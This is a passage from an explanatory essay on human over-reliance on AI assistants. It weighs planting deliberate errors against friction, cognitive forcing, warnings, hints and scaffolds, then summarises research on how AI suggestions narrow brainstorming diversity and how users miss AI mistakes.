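These figures overstate the benefit of planting errors. In Becker and colleagues' later experiments, detection of the target planted most often rose by about eight percentage points. If the worker went from catching 50% of errors to 58%, she would still miss between eight and nine real ones, even if the employer removed every planted error. In the original example, if half of the real errors were unlike the planted ones and she still caught only half of those, she would miss seven real errors instead of four.

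The table also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the worker originally queries 2% of the correct outputs, or about 20. If she reaches 80% detection purely by becoming more suspicious, her *d′* stays at 2.05 and she queries about 11% of the correct outputs. She then catches six more real errors but makes about 105 needless queries instead of 20.

### Deception, harm and wasted time

Planting errors means showing people statements that the designer knows to be false, which critics can call deceptive. But people can agree to this without knowing which outputs will be affected, as airport screeners do. Planted errors can also work when people are told about each one afterward. Becker's students who saw a message after every planted target still improved, and they found more targets overall than those who did not get this feedback.

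Agreement of this kind can't excuse telling people that a good model is unreliable, because the warning works only if they believe it, and anyone who knew enough to agree to it would know it was false. A company could truthfully say that its assistant makes mistakes and describe where they tend to occur, which would give users a reason to check that still holds as they gain experience with the tool. A worker's consent also doesn't cover other people, such as a patient or customer who relies on a letter or contract in which the worker missed a planted error.

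Users who don't check are most at risk. In the example, someone who accepts everything would pass on 70 errors instead of 20 unless the employer undid the planted ones. The airport avoids this by making the screener examine the bag again without the fake. A company could similarly hold back each output until a worker has accepted or rejected it and the software has removed any planted error. An ordinary chat has no such step, so the user preparing her talk might read the wrong year, remember it and close the window before the correction appears.

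Planted errors might also damage people's trust in the tool. A user who sees errors in 7% of outputs may conclude that the assistant is worse than it is, and reject good answers or stop using it. Labelling each planted error after she has responded would let her ignore it when judging the assistant's accuracy. But the labels could also lead her to trust the assistant too much. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see fake threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no fake. Likewise, a user who questions a claim and learns that it wasn't planted might take this as confirmation that the claim is true.

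The scheme also takes time. Suppose the worker spends 30 seconds on each check and catches every error in the outputs she checks. To go from catching half of the errors to catching 80%, she must check 300 more outputs, which takes two and a half hours. She finds six more real errors, so each extra one takes 25 minutes, not counting the time she spends correcting planted errors. The extra checking may be worthwhile for prescriptions, but it is hardly worthwhile for the paint colours of bridges.

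Finally, people may learn to tell planted errors from real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that 34% of the fake threats at one airport looked artificial or appeared in an unrealistic setting. This was true of 8% of fakes inside bags and 65% of fakes among loose items on trays, where a gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle.

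At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught more of the fakes over the years. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. They also caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items in the covert tests, which suggests the fakes were easier to spot.

Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that an AI has really made, which would help with this as long as they matched the errors the current model makes. An employer would still need to count real errors separately, by having someone else check a sample of the finished work. If the employer counted only the planted errors that workers caught, the figures could improve every month while just as many real errors got through.

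## Ways to keep users thinking without adding errors

Designers plant errors to give users a reason to check answers. They can also leave the answers unchanged and adjust things like when an answer appears, what the user must do first or how long a check takes. *Friction* is an interface step that makes the user think before receiving or accepting an output.

If friction and gentler measures such as warnings work, designers don't need to make an assistant less accurate to keep its users alert. To work, these measures must help users reject wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones, and the gain must be worth the extra time.

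### Deciding before seeing the answer

*Cognitive forcing* interrupts someone making a quick judgement so that they have to reason. Doctors used it before AI researchers did, for example by ruling out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would save. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

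Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they either decided alone and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| Group | Right, all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
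|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but people without AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Those meals were a quarter of the total, so the 19-point gain on them should have raised the overall score by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. People in the forcing groups must therefore have done about five points worse on meals where the AI was right, either because they overruled good advice or because they never clicked to see it.

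The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that improve reliance. But in a study described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. A prompt that makes people think the first time may later be dismissed without thought.

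Newer assistants often show a plan before they start work, which gives users something else to check. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review five AI-written plans and the accompanying drafts. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a step in the wrong place. One group answered short quizzes about each plan's assumptions. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth had no prompts.

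The abstract reports that the quizzes about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who took the quizzes missed fewer errors than people who got the what-if questions, but not significantly fewer than people with no prompts. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the quiz group's odds of judging the work correctly were less than half those of the unprompted group. The two analyses point in opposite directions, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either prompt to none.

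### Explanations and the cost of a check

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often treat an AI's explanation as a sign of general competence instead of examining it to see where the AI went wrong. Their experiment can't confirm this, because every group that got suggestions also got explanations.

Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and also concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even encourage misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

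Explanations seem to help when they save the user effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A link that opens the official inquiry at the right page helps the user preparing her talk to check what year a bridge fell, while a fluent paragraph about why it fell does not.

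With the assistant that gets 1% of its facts wrong, a two-minute check was worth making only if a mistake would cause her more than about 222 minutes of trouble. If the link cuts the check to ten seconds, the threshold drops to about 19 minutes.

If each check took two minutes, the assistant would have to get 12% of its facts wrong for the threshold to be that low. Making checks twelve times faster therefore gives her as much reason to check as making the assistant wrong twelve times as often, and her first draft of the slides has far fewer errors. She may still not check, though. The link must also lead to a source that the assistant didn't write.

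### Warnings

Most chatbots already display a warning that AI can make mistakes, which many people know without being told. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*).

The survey also asked people whether they check the AI's results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they did at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. A quarter mentioned comparing the answer with other sources. Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious, but that won't catch a wrong year in a fluent sentence. These are self-reports, so some people may have described what they think they should do.

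Respondents then marked phrases in sample notices that they liked or disliked. About four people liked "Verify the results" for every one who disliked it, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". Kelley and colleagues recommend giving clear advice on how to check instead of repeating vague warnings. That is sensible, but they didn't measure whether any of the phrases led people to check more.

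Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether a warning changes people's behaviour. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law-school admission test and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the advice with a disclaimer, another saw it with uncertain words highlighted, a third got guidance without a stated answer, and a fourth got ordinary advice.

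All three measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people use less of the advice, good or bad. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect and lowered people's opinion of the advice.

A plain warning can therefore help, with little downside, when people are able to reason about the answer. But the effect may not last. Bo and colleagues gave each person only four questions, so nobody had time to start ignoring the disclaimer. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, warned students still adopted a chatbot's wrong answers when they got no feedback on their performance.

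### Hints instead of answers

Withholding the AI's answer is a stronger measure than warning people about it. In a study by Bo and colleagues, people who got guidance without a stated answer were better on both tasks at keeping their own answers when they should, but they needed significantly more time.

More help can sometimes make errors easier to catch. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of an AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the whole solution. A complete solution may give people more places to spot a mistake.

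Hints are easier to justify when the aim is to learn. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and others, 2025) reports a school trial in which pupils practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, with a version built to give hints, or without AI, and later sat an exam without AI. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial among several field studies in which AI tended to improve students' work while they had it and to lower their results once they lost it. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would therefore have misjudged how much the pupils had learned.

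Accounts of the hint version differ. Kewenig and colleagues write that guardrails "reversed the harm", while Liu and colleagues describe a smaller drop in later performance. Either result favours hints over a plain chatbot. But hints could remove the harm without teaching pupils more than they would have learned without AI, so a school deciding whether to introduce a chatbot at all needs a comparison with unaided pupils.

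### Making users say what they want

A chatbot will write a full report from one vague sentence, which lets users skip the question of what the report is for. Kewenig and colleagues tested an interface that prompts users to answer that question first. They call it a *metacognitive scaffold* because it helps people plan and monitor their own thinking.

In their experiment, 297 American workers each wrote two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one recommending whether a city should adopt a four-day week and the other advising a client on hybrid work. For the first brief, half used the scaffold. After typing a request, they saw a panel prompting them for the message, the reader and the result they wanted, then a second panel with choices of approach, structure and points to consider. The other half used an ordinary chat window beside an editable document. Everyone wrote the second brief without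 the scaffold.

| Measure | Scaffold group | Ordinary group |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental load during first brief (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Quality of prompts for second brief (0 to 39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |

The scaffold group wrote better briefs, by 0.29 standard deviations on the first and 0.21 on the second. Both groups spent about the same time on the second brief, so extra time can't explain the improvement there. Workers in the scaffold group seem to have learned something about giving instructions, at least for the rest of the session.

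Human raters' scores showed larger improvements in the briefs than GPT-5.4's did. GPT-5.4 scored all 594 briefs on a four-point scale, with gains of 0.09 and 0.07 points. Human raters scored 107 of them, and both gains were more than 0.4. But the scaffold group used more headings and other formatting, which the human raters saw and Kewenig and colleagues removed before GPT-5.4 scored the text.

Three days later, 65% of the scaffold group could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Only 159 people answered this follow-up, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Being able to name a topic is also very weak evidence of having thought about it.

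The experiment shows that planning helps people get better work from an AI, but not whether it helps them catch errors, because the researchers didn't count mistakes in the AI's drafts or record who caught them. People who planned may also have read the drafts more critically, but the experiment didn't test that. The scaffold also didn't engage everyone. On the second brief, 37% of the people who had used it pasted in much of the task's wording as a prompt, compared with 44% of those who hadn't, even though the best briefs could earn a bonus.

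### Reviewing an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task, such as comparing prices across websites, in many steps and keeps a record of what it did. Users who come back to the finished task have to find any errors in pages of text and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well users find these errors with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser.

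In a preliminary study, twelve employees of a large technology firm asked the agent questions and could correct it as it worked. One question was how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant step. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a question mark meant that it didn't know whether it had, and a red cross meant that something contradicted the requirement. Twelve other employees, who could browse the web freely, judged finished tasks using either this interface or the ordinary record. Half of the tasks had wrong answers.

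| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The rise in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. Calculations from the published averages show that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary record and the new interface, so the gain came from rejecting fewer right answers. With the new interface, people found errors somewhat faster but felt surer about the ones they missed.

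With twelve participants, all of these differences are uncertain, and the interval for the time saved includes zero. The ticks plausibly explain the added confidence, though. They reflected the agent's own reasoning, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. One participant accepted a set of results because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

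The interface could help with such errors only if it checked claims against something other than the agent's account, for example by reopening the ticket page and comparing the price. Users would then also have good reason to trust a tick.

### People often dislike what helps them

Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Friction may have caused both results, since it makes people think but also annoys them. But people who catch an AI's mistakes have good reason to rate it lower, so catching them could partly explain the low ratings. On average, people liked the forcing designs only slightly less than the others (3.6 against 3.8 out of 5), a difference that could be due to chance.

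The scaffold experiment is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to use the scaffold. Those who used it rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. Users notice the eleven extra minutes, but they never see the weaker brief they would have written without it. One respondent to Kelley and colleagues' survey complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

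Designs that users like can also fail. People who tried the new agent interface appreciated its help with navigation but did not catch more errors. A company that chose designs by asking users which they preferred could easily drop one that works and keep one that makes people overconfident.

People can, in principle, want a tool that makes them do some of the thinking. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) examines 49 essays by secondary-school students in Switzerland on whether AI changes what it means to learn. In 26 of them, students described AI that supports thinking instead of replacing it, for example by asking questions and withholding solutions. But it is harder to choose such a tool the night before a deadline than to want one while writing an essay about learning.

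The people who most need a push to think may benefit least from it. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants into halves by *need for cognition*, psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys hard thinking. For meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of choices that were fully correct, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed thinking more. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance.

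This gap is less clear than it looks, because the two halves gained about the same (21 and 17 points) on the simpler task of identifying the main source of carbohydrate. The study of psychiatric cases does support the gap, since forcing failed there particularly among people low in need for cognition.

The half who enjoyed thinking also disliked being forced to do it, and they trusted the forcing designs less. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest stricter forcing for people less inclined to think hard, who didn't seem to mind it. A designer would need a fair way to identify these people, and users might object if an assistant made them wait because they had been classified as lazy.

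### Friction compared with planted errors

Friction is clearly more honest than planted errors, because it doesn't require designers to show users false statements. Designers can still mislead users about the friction itself. During the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image, but the AI was simulated and had nothing to process. A message that the answer would appear in 30 seconds would have been true.

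Friction also does less harm than planted errors when it fails to make users think, because a user who ignores a prompt loses only a few seconds and has no planted error to pass on.

Delays compare less favourably with planted errors on time. For the worker who reviews 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and catches half of the errors, a 30-second delay before each output would add more than eight hours. If the delay reduced over-reliance by 16 points, as the forcing designs did in the meal experiment, she would catch about three more errors, or one for every two and a half hours or more of added time. Planted errors took 25 minutes per extra error caught, but that figure relied on an assumed improvement.

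Designers can save users time by slowing them down only where it is likely to help, as Buçinca and colleagues propose. Suppose software could pick out 100 outputs that contained half of the errors. Delaying only those would take 50 minutes and catch between one and two more errors, or about half an hour per extra error caught. This requires the AI to estimate, at least roughly, where it is likely to be wrong, and it adds no protection against the other half of the errors.

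The evidence for friction is more direct than the evidence for planted errors, because researchers have tested friction on people receiving AI advice. It reduced over-reliance on some tasks but not on others, and seldom led to better decisions overall. The evidence for planted errors comes from studies of people searching X-rays and arrays of letters. No one seems to have compared the two methods on the same task.

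An employer could test friction before adopting it by planting errors, much as Ghosh and colleagues did with their plans. Workers would review a batch of outputs that nobody was going to use, and only some of the workers would see the new prompt. If those workers caught no more of the planted errors than the others, the employer could drop the prompt before it added half a minute to each review.

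## What AI does to brainstorming

If the user preparing her talk on bridges asks an assistant for ten topics instead of ten facts, she can't look up whether "songs about bridges" is correct. Even a bad suggestion may remind her of a better topic. The list can also make her talk worse without containing anything false, if it limits her to a few obvious topics or she picks a dull one.

A few suggestions do have obvious faults. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for five days, then asked them for unusual uses of a household item. The AI offered some impossible uses, and people who had talked to a personalised chatbot did not accept significantly more of these than people who had talked to an ordinary one. But most poor ideas are possible, and their faults are a matter of judgement.

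### Producing ideas and choosing among them

Complacency means something different when people produce ideas than when they choose among them. While producing topics, the user needs to check what the list leaves out. If all ten topics are about famous collapses, a complacent user doesn't ask what other kinds of talk she could give. This resembles an omission error, because nothing on the screen shows her what is missing. When choosing, she needs to check the topics themselves, for example whether one rests on a mistaken premise or would bore her audience, but a complacent user takes the first one that sounds good.

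Users can put off judging ideas without being complacent, as long as they judge them eventually. Osborn's classic rules from 1953, which *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) lists, are to delay judgement, welcome wild ideas, produce as many ideas as possible and combine them.

Judging an AI's ideas well may not help people improve their own. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review by Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which students rated designs by GPT-3.5 and then revised their own. Students with more expertise and creative ability made better revisions, but those who had judged the AI's designs more accurately did not.

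### Measuring how different ideas are

Researchers usually measure idea diversity with software that turns each idea into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the similarity of two ideas is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the arrows have length 1, the software calculates the cosine by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The diversity of a set of ideas is 1 minus the average similarity of all its pairs.

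Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example with made-up values.

| Topic | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Famous bridge collapses | (1, 0) |
| Bridges that nearly fell | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Songs about bridges | (0, 1) |

The two topics about failures have a similarity of 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96. The songs have a similarity of 0 to the collapses and 0.28 to the near misses. The three similarities average 0.41, so the diversity is 0.59. If the user replaces the songs with "the worst bridge disasters", at (0.96, −0.28), the similarities become 0.96, 0.96 and 0.84, and the diversity drops to 0.08.

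A second speaker might get the same three original topics from the same assistant. Each speaker's list still scores 0.59, but the two lists together contain no more topics than either list alone. Researchers therefore measure diversity both within one person's list and across many people's lists.

The score doesn't measure quality, so ten random sentences would do very well. It can also reflect differences in wording rather than ideas.

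### Better ideas, but more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this trade-off, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

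Access to one AI idea raised the stories' novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Usefulness ratings, which covered things like whether a publisher might develop the story, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. The writers who scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing. Writers with AI did not rate their own stories significantly higher than writers without it did, so they seem not to have noticed the improvement.

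The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points with access to one AI idea and 0.72 with access to five. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so both increases were about a tenth of that range.

The effect can be much larger on a narrow task. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), reanalysed experiments in which each person submitted one idea for a gift, a toy or a new use for a household item, with or without ChatGPT. For a toy made from a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with others, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas from people working without AI were all unique. Across five experiments, ChatGPT significantly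 reduced diversity in 37 of 45 comparisons.

Users can't easily see this happening. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which each person's ideas were about as diverse with ChatGPT as with a tool that didn't use AI, but the group's ideas as a whole were less diverse.

Whether the narrowing matters depends on how good the ideas are. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas that business students produced in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4. The products had to suit college students and cost $50 or less. College-age Americans said how likely they were to buy each one.

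| Source | Ideas | Average purchase intent | Ideas among the best 40 | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 40.4% | 5 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 46.4% | 15 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, shown six good examples | 100 | 49.3% | 20 | 0.43 |

GPT-4's ideas were better and more alike. When the researchers had a language model rewrite every idea, 80% to 90% of the gap in diversity remained, so most of the gap came from the ideas rather than their wording.

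Someone who needs a single good product mostly cares about the best idea on the list. In these data, 2.5% of the students' ideas and 17.5% of GPT-4's were among the best 40. Ten student ideas drawn at random therefore have about a 22% chance of including at least one of the best. Ten GPT-4 ideas would still have a 32% chance even if they overlapped so much that they amounted to only two. For someone designing one product, GPT-4's ideas would have to be extremely similar to each other for that to outweigh their higher quality.

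The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had produced, the less people wanted to buy it. However, people surveyed as buyers may undervalue an idea that seems strange at first, and the students' ideas were on average a little more novel than GPT-4's.

The balance changes when many people draw on the same tool. It doesn't matter to the user whether her topic resembles someone else's if she is the only speaker that evening. If ten speakers at a conference ask the same assistant for topics, though, the organisers may get four talks about one collapse. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, model this crowding. If *X* other people use the tool, and *D* is how much more alike two of its outputs are than two people's unaided ideas, the chance that the tool causes at least one overlap is roughly

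1 − e^(−*D* × *X*).

If *D* is 0.01, the chance of at least one collision is about 10% with 10 other users and 63% with 100. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats extra similarity as the chance of a collision. But it does show why each user can be right to use the tool even though the group ends up with less to choose from.

Azad and Baten also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, smartphone slogans and unusual uses for common objects. On all three tasks, each model's responses were less diverse than those of unaided people. This comparison covers only the models' own responses, and people who edit or reject them might end up with more varied work.

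Youngblood and colleagues object that most such experiments pool work that people did separately, whereas people usually build on one another's ideas. In one study they describe, people and AI models passed stories along a network, each choosing and rewriting a neighbour's story. AI-only networks began with the most diverse stories, but those from mixed networks later became more diverse. The AI models replaced much of what they received with new material, while people kept characters and storylines going. So shared use of AI does not always narrow a group's ideas, though an office where everyone separately asks the same chatbot for suggestions looks more like the experiments that found narrowing.

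### Staying close to the AI's example

One reason for the narrowing is *fixation*, in which people stay close to an example they have seen. Doshi and Hauser found that stories by writers with access to AI were about 5% more similar to GPT-4's suggestions than stories written without it were.

The effect also appears in visual design. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and others in which people sketched designs with the image generator Midjourney, Google's image search or no aid. The Midjourney group produced less varied and less original designs than the other groups, and often copied elements of the AI's images. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) notes that people in that experiment could also stop fixating on the original example and fixate on the AI's material instead. In the 2026 paper's own design sessions,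 participants often corrected or added to the AI's output instead of starting again with a different structure.

*Inkspire* (2025) reports that experiments on generative AI and design fixation have produced contradictory results. In principle, an AI's suggestions might also help people think of things they would have missed.

*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* tested this by having 75 people brainstorm in an app, either alone or with the option of requesting ideas from a language model. The combined lists of people and AI beat those of people working alone on number, range, novelty and value, but the advantage seems to have come from the AI's own ideas. When it came to ideas people had thought of themselves, those with the AI did no better than those without it, and may have produced fewer.

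The researchers discuss whether this is *smart loafing*, which means sensibly leaving work to a capable partner to save effort. That would fit the view that relying on a good tool is often right. However, participants who used the AI did not report a significantly lower mental load, perhaps because reading and judging its suggestions also took effort.

### Creativity after the AI is gone

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI help affects the ideas people have later, when they work alone. In one experiment, 460 people listed creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe, with two minutes for each object. For the first three, one group saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o, another saw seven strategies for thinking of uses, and a third had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a fourth object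 without help.

On the last object, people who had seen strategies produced ideas that were less original and more alike than those of people who had never had help. People who had seen finished ideas did not differ significantly from the unaided group on either measure. Strategies may have done more harm because people can apply them to any object, whereas an idea for using a tyre is little help with a shoe.

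In a second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that links three others, such as "book" for *shelf*, *log* and *worm*. Some saw GPT-4o's answer, some were given words associated with each clue and encouraged to find the link themselves, and some had no help. When everyone later worked without help, the group that had been guided scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the group that had never had help. The group that had seen answers did not score significantly lower.

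This complicates the case for hints. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment, the people who did well after asking for hints had chosen to use the chatbot that way. Kumar and colleagues assigned the type of help at random, and people given guidance did worse than people given answers, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

The test came about a minute after the help ended, so the results don't show deskilling. The strategies and guidance also took more effort to use, and Kumar and colleagues suggest people may simply have been tired.

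People did not defer much to the AI while they had its ideas, either. The suggested uses scored 3.25 out of 5 for originality, nearly half a point more than the ideas people submitted after seeing them. People could have copied all seven suggestions, but they submitted about five ideas on average. Perhaps they misjudged the AI's ideas, or perhaps they wanted to think of their own. Either way, they would have scored higher by relying on the AI more, unlike the people who accepted a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles. People may be more willing to ignore suggestions when they are asked to be creative than when a question has a single right answer.

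### Journalists who filmed the AI's mistakes

People can be much less selective when the AI's suggestion is already finished work. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) followed five student journalists for 14 weeks as they turned news articles into short TikTok videos. A tool based on GPT-4 suggested characters and a premise for each story, then wrote a script. The students could edit or regenerate everything before acting out the script on camera. An editor then reviewed the video.

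The students made 26 videos and published 16, which drew over 500,000 views. The editor counted 15 major errors, meaning errors that required reshooting a whole video, and 19 minor ones. She traced 11 of the major errors and 15 of the minor ones to the AI. The students had spoken these lines aloud, so they can't have missed the errors by skimming.

Many of the errors were in tone. Some scripts made a news story sound like an advertisement. Others contained odd phrases such as "a little bird told me", which is a poor way to attribute information in a news report. When the editor asked why they had kept such lines, they typically replied, "I guess it seemed OK."

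Two professional television journalists who used the tool for four weeks did much the same. Four of the six major errors in their videos and five of the eight minor ones came from the AI. One journalist filmed a line about "training" railings and, when asked whether this was a real expression, answered, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

These counts don't give an over-reliance rate, because nobody recorded how many of the AI's errors the student journalists removed before filming. The students said they rewrote about half of each script, so they may have caught many. They also used the tool for 20 of the 26 videos, so it isn't surprising that most errors came from it. A single editor, one of the researchers, decided what counted as an error and where it came from.

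Even so, the journalists accepted lines their training should have led them to question. Wang and colleagues suggest the journalists treated the AI as the expert because making this kind of video was new to them. Their work improved with practice and the editor's criticism. Every student's first video needed a full reshoot, but two students eventually made videos that needed no changes, and both professionals did so by their third video. Having someone point out the errors seems to have helped, as in the experiments where people argued with a chatbot.

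### Do odd or wrong suggestions help?

Some researchers think an AI's mistakes can make people more creative. *E.A.R.T.H* (2025) calls these mistakes raw creative material, and reports that unlikely outputs could be turned into more original slogans than conventional outputs could. But the system filtered, ranked and rebuilt these outputs first, and the test of more than 500 slogans did not examine how flawed suggestions affect a person's own ideas. *E.A.R.T.H* also cites Doshi and Hauser as evidence that flawed responses help, although their experiment varied how many ideas writers could request, not how flawed the ideas were.

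*HALO* (2026) cites a study in which car designers described taking inspiration from twisted and blurred AI images. This shows that a flawed image can be useful, but not that it is more useful than a good one. No one seems to have given some people flawed suggestions and others sound ones, then compared the range of ideas each group produced.

The evidence that randomness can widen a search is better. Youngblood and colleagues describe a game in which each player had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' while seeing only those neighbours. Groups sometimes got stuck. Bots that made some random choices helped, but only if they were near the centre of the network and chose randomly only occasionally. However, this game has a right answer and players could see when they had not reached it, whereas someone with a dull list of topics gets no such signal.

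Terwiesch and colleagues tested randomness on the AI itself by adding different material to GPT-4o's instructions. The table shows how diverse its product ideas were. The students' ideas scored 0.773 on the same scale.

| Added to the instructions | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.679 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 |
| A random design constraint, such as folding flat to fit in an envelope | 0.735 |
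| A random type of customer, such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 |

The sonnets made almost no difference, so randomness helped mainly when it was related to the task. Asking the AI twice in a row to make each idea bolder reduced diversity to 0.575, partly because many of the products acquired a scent. None of the additions was an error. Making a product fold is a real design problem, whereas a false claim about bridges gives the user nothing to solve unless she realises it is false.

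The journalists' experience suggests that this recognition is what matters. When the AI wrote a playful script about domestic abuse, the student working on the story saw that the tone was wrong and wrote her own script, casting a women's shelter as the expert. It became the team's most viewed video by far. Another student rescued a terrible joke by delivering it sarcastically. Both students knew the suggestion was bad and replaced or adapted it, but when students mistook a bad line for a good one, they just filmed it.

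For this reason, the claim that odd suggestions help people think doesn't apply to an assistant that presents its mistakes as good advice. *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), a study of music students, found that AI's polished output tended to make them settle on an idea early. The paper proposes rough or ambiguous suggestions instead, or a "wild ideas" mode that tells users to treat suggestions as a starting point. The study did not test these proposals, but an assistant could label sound suggestions as starting points just as easily as flawed ones.

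## How to design a brainstorming tool that leaves the thinking to its user

Suppose a clinic manager, a nurse and a booking clerk have an hour to find ways to get more patients to attend their hospital appointments. A chatbot could give them ten ideas in under a minute. They might then spend the hour discussing those ten and miss another idea that the nurse would have had from what she knows about her patients.

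Anyone building a tool for this team has to decide when the AI joins in, what form its suggestions take, whether it challenges the team, how many ideas it offers, who ranks them and how it marks claims that need checking. The evidence on timing is fairly good, but much of the rest is still guesswork.

### When the AI joins in

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play city councillors. A company had contaminated the water supply and was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some of them irrelevant or unreliable, and wrote an essay explaining whether the city should accept the offer.

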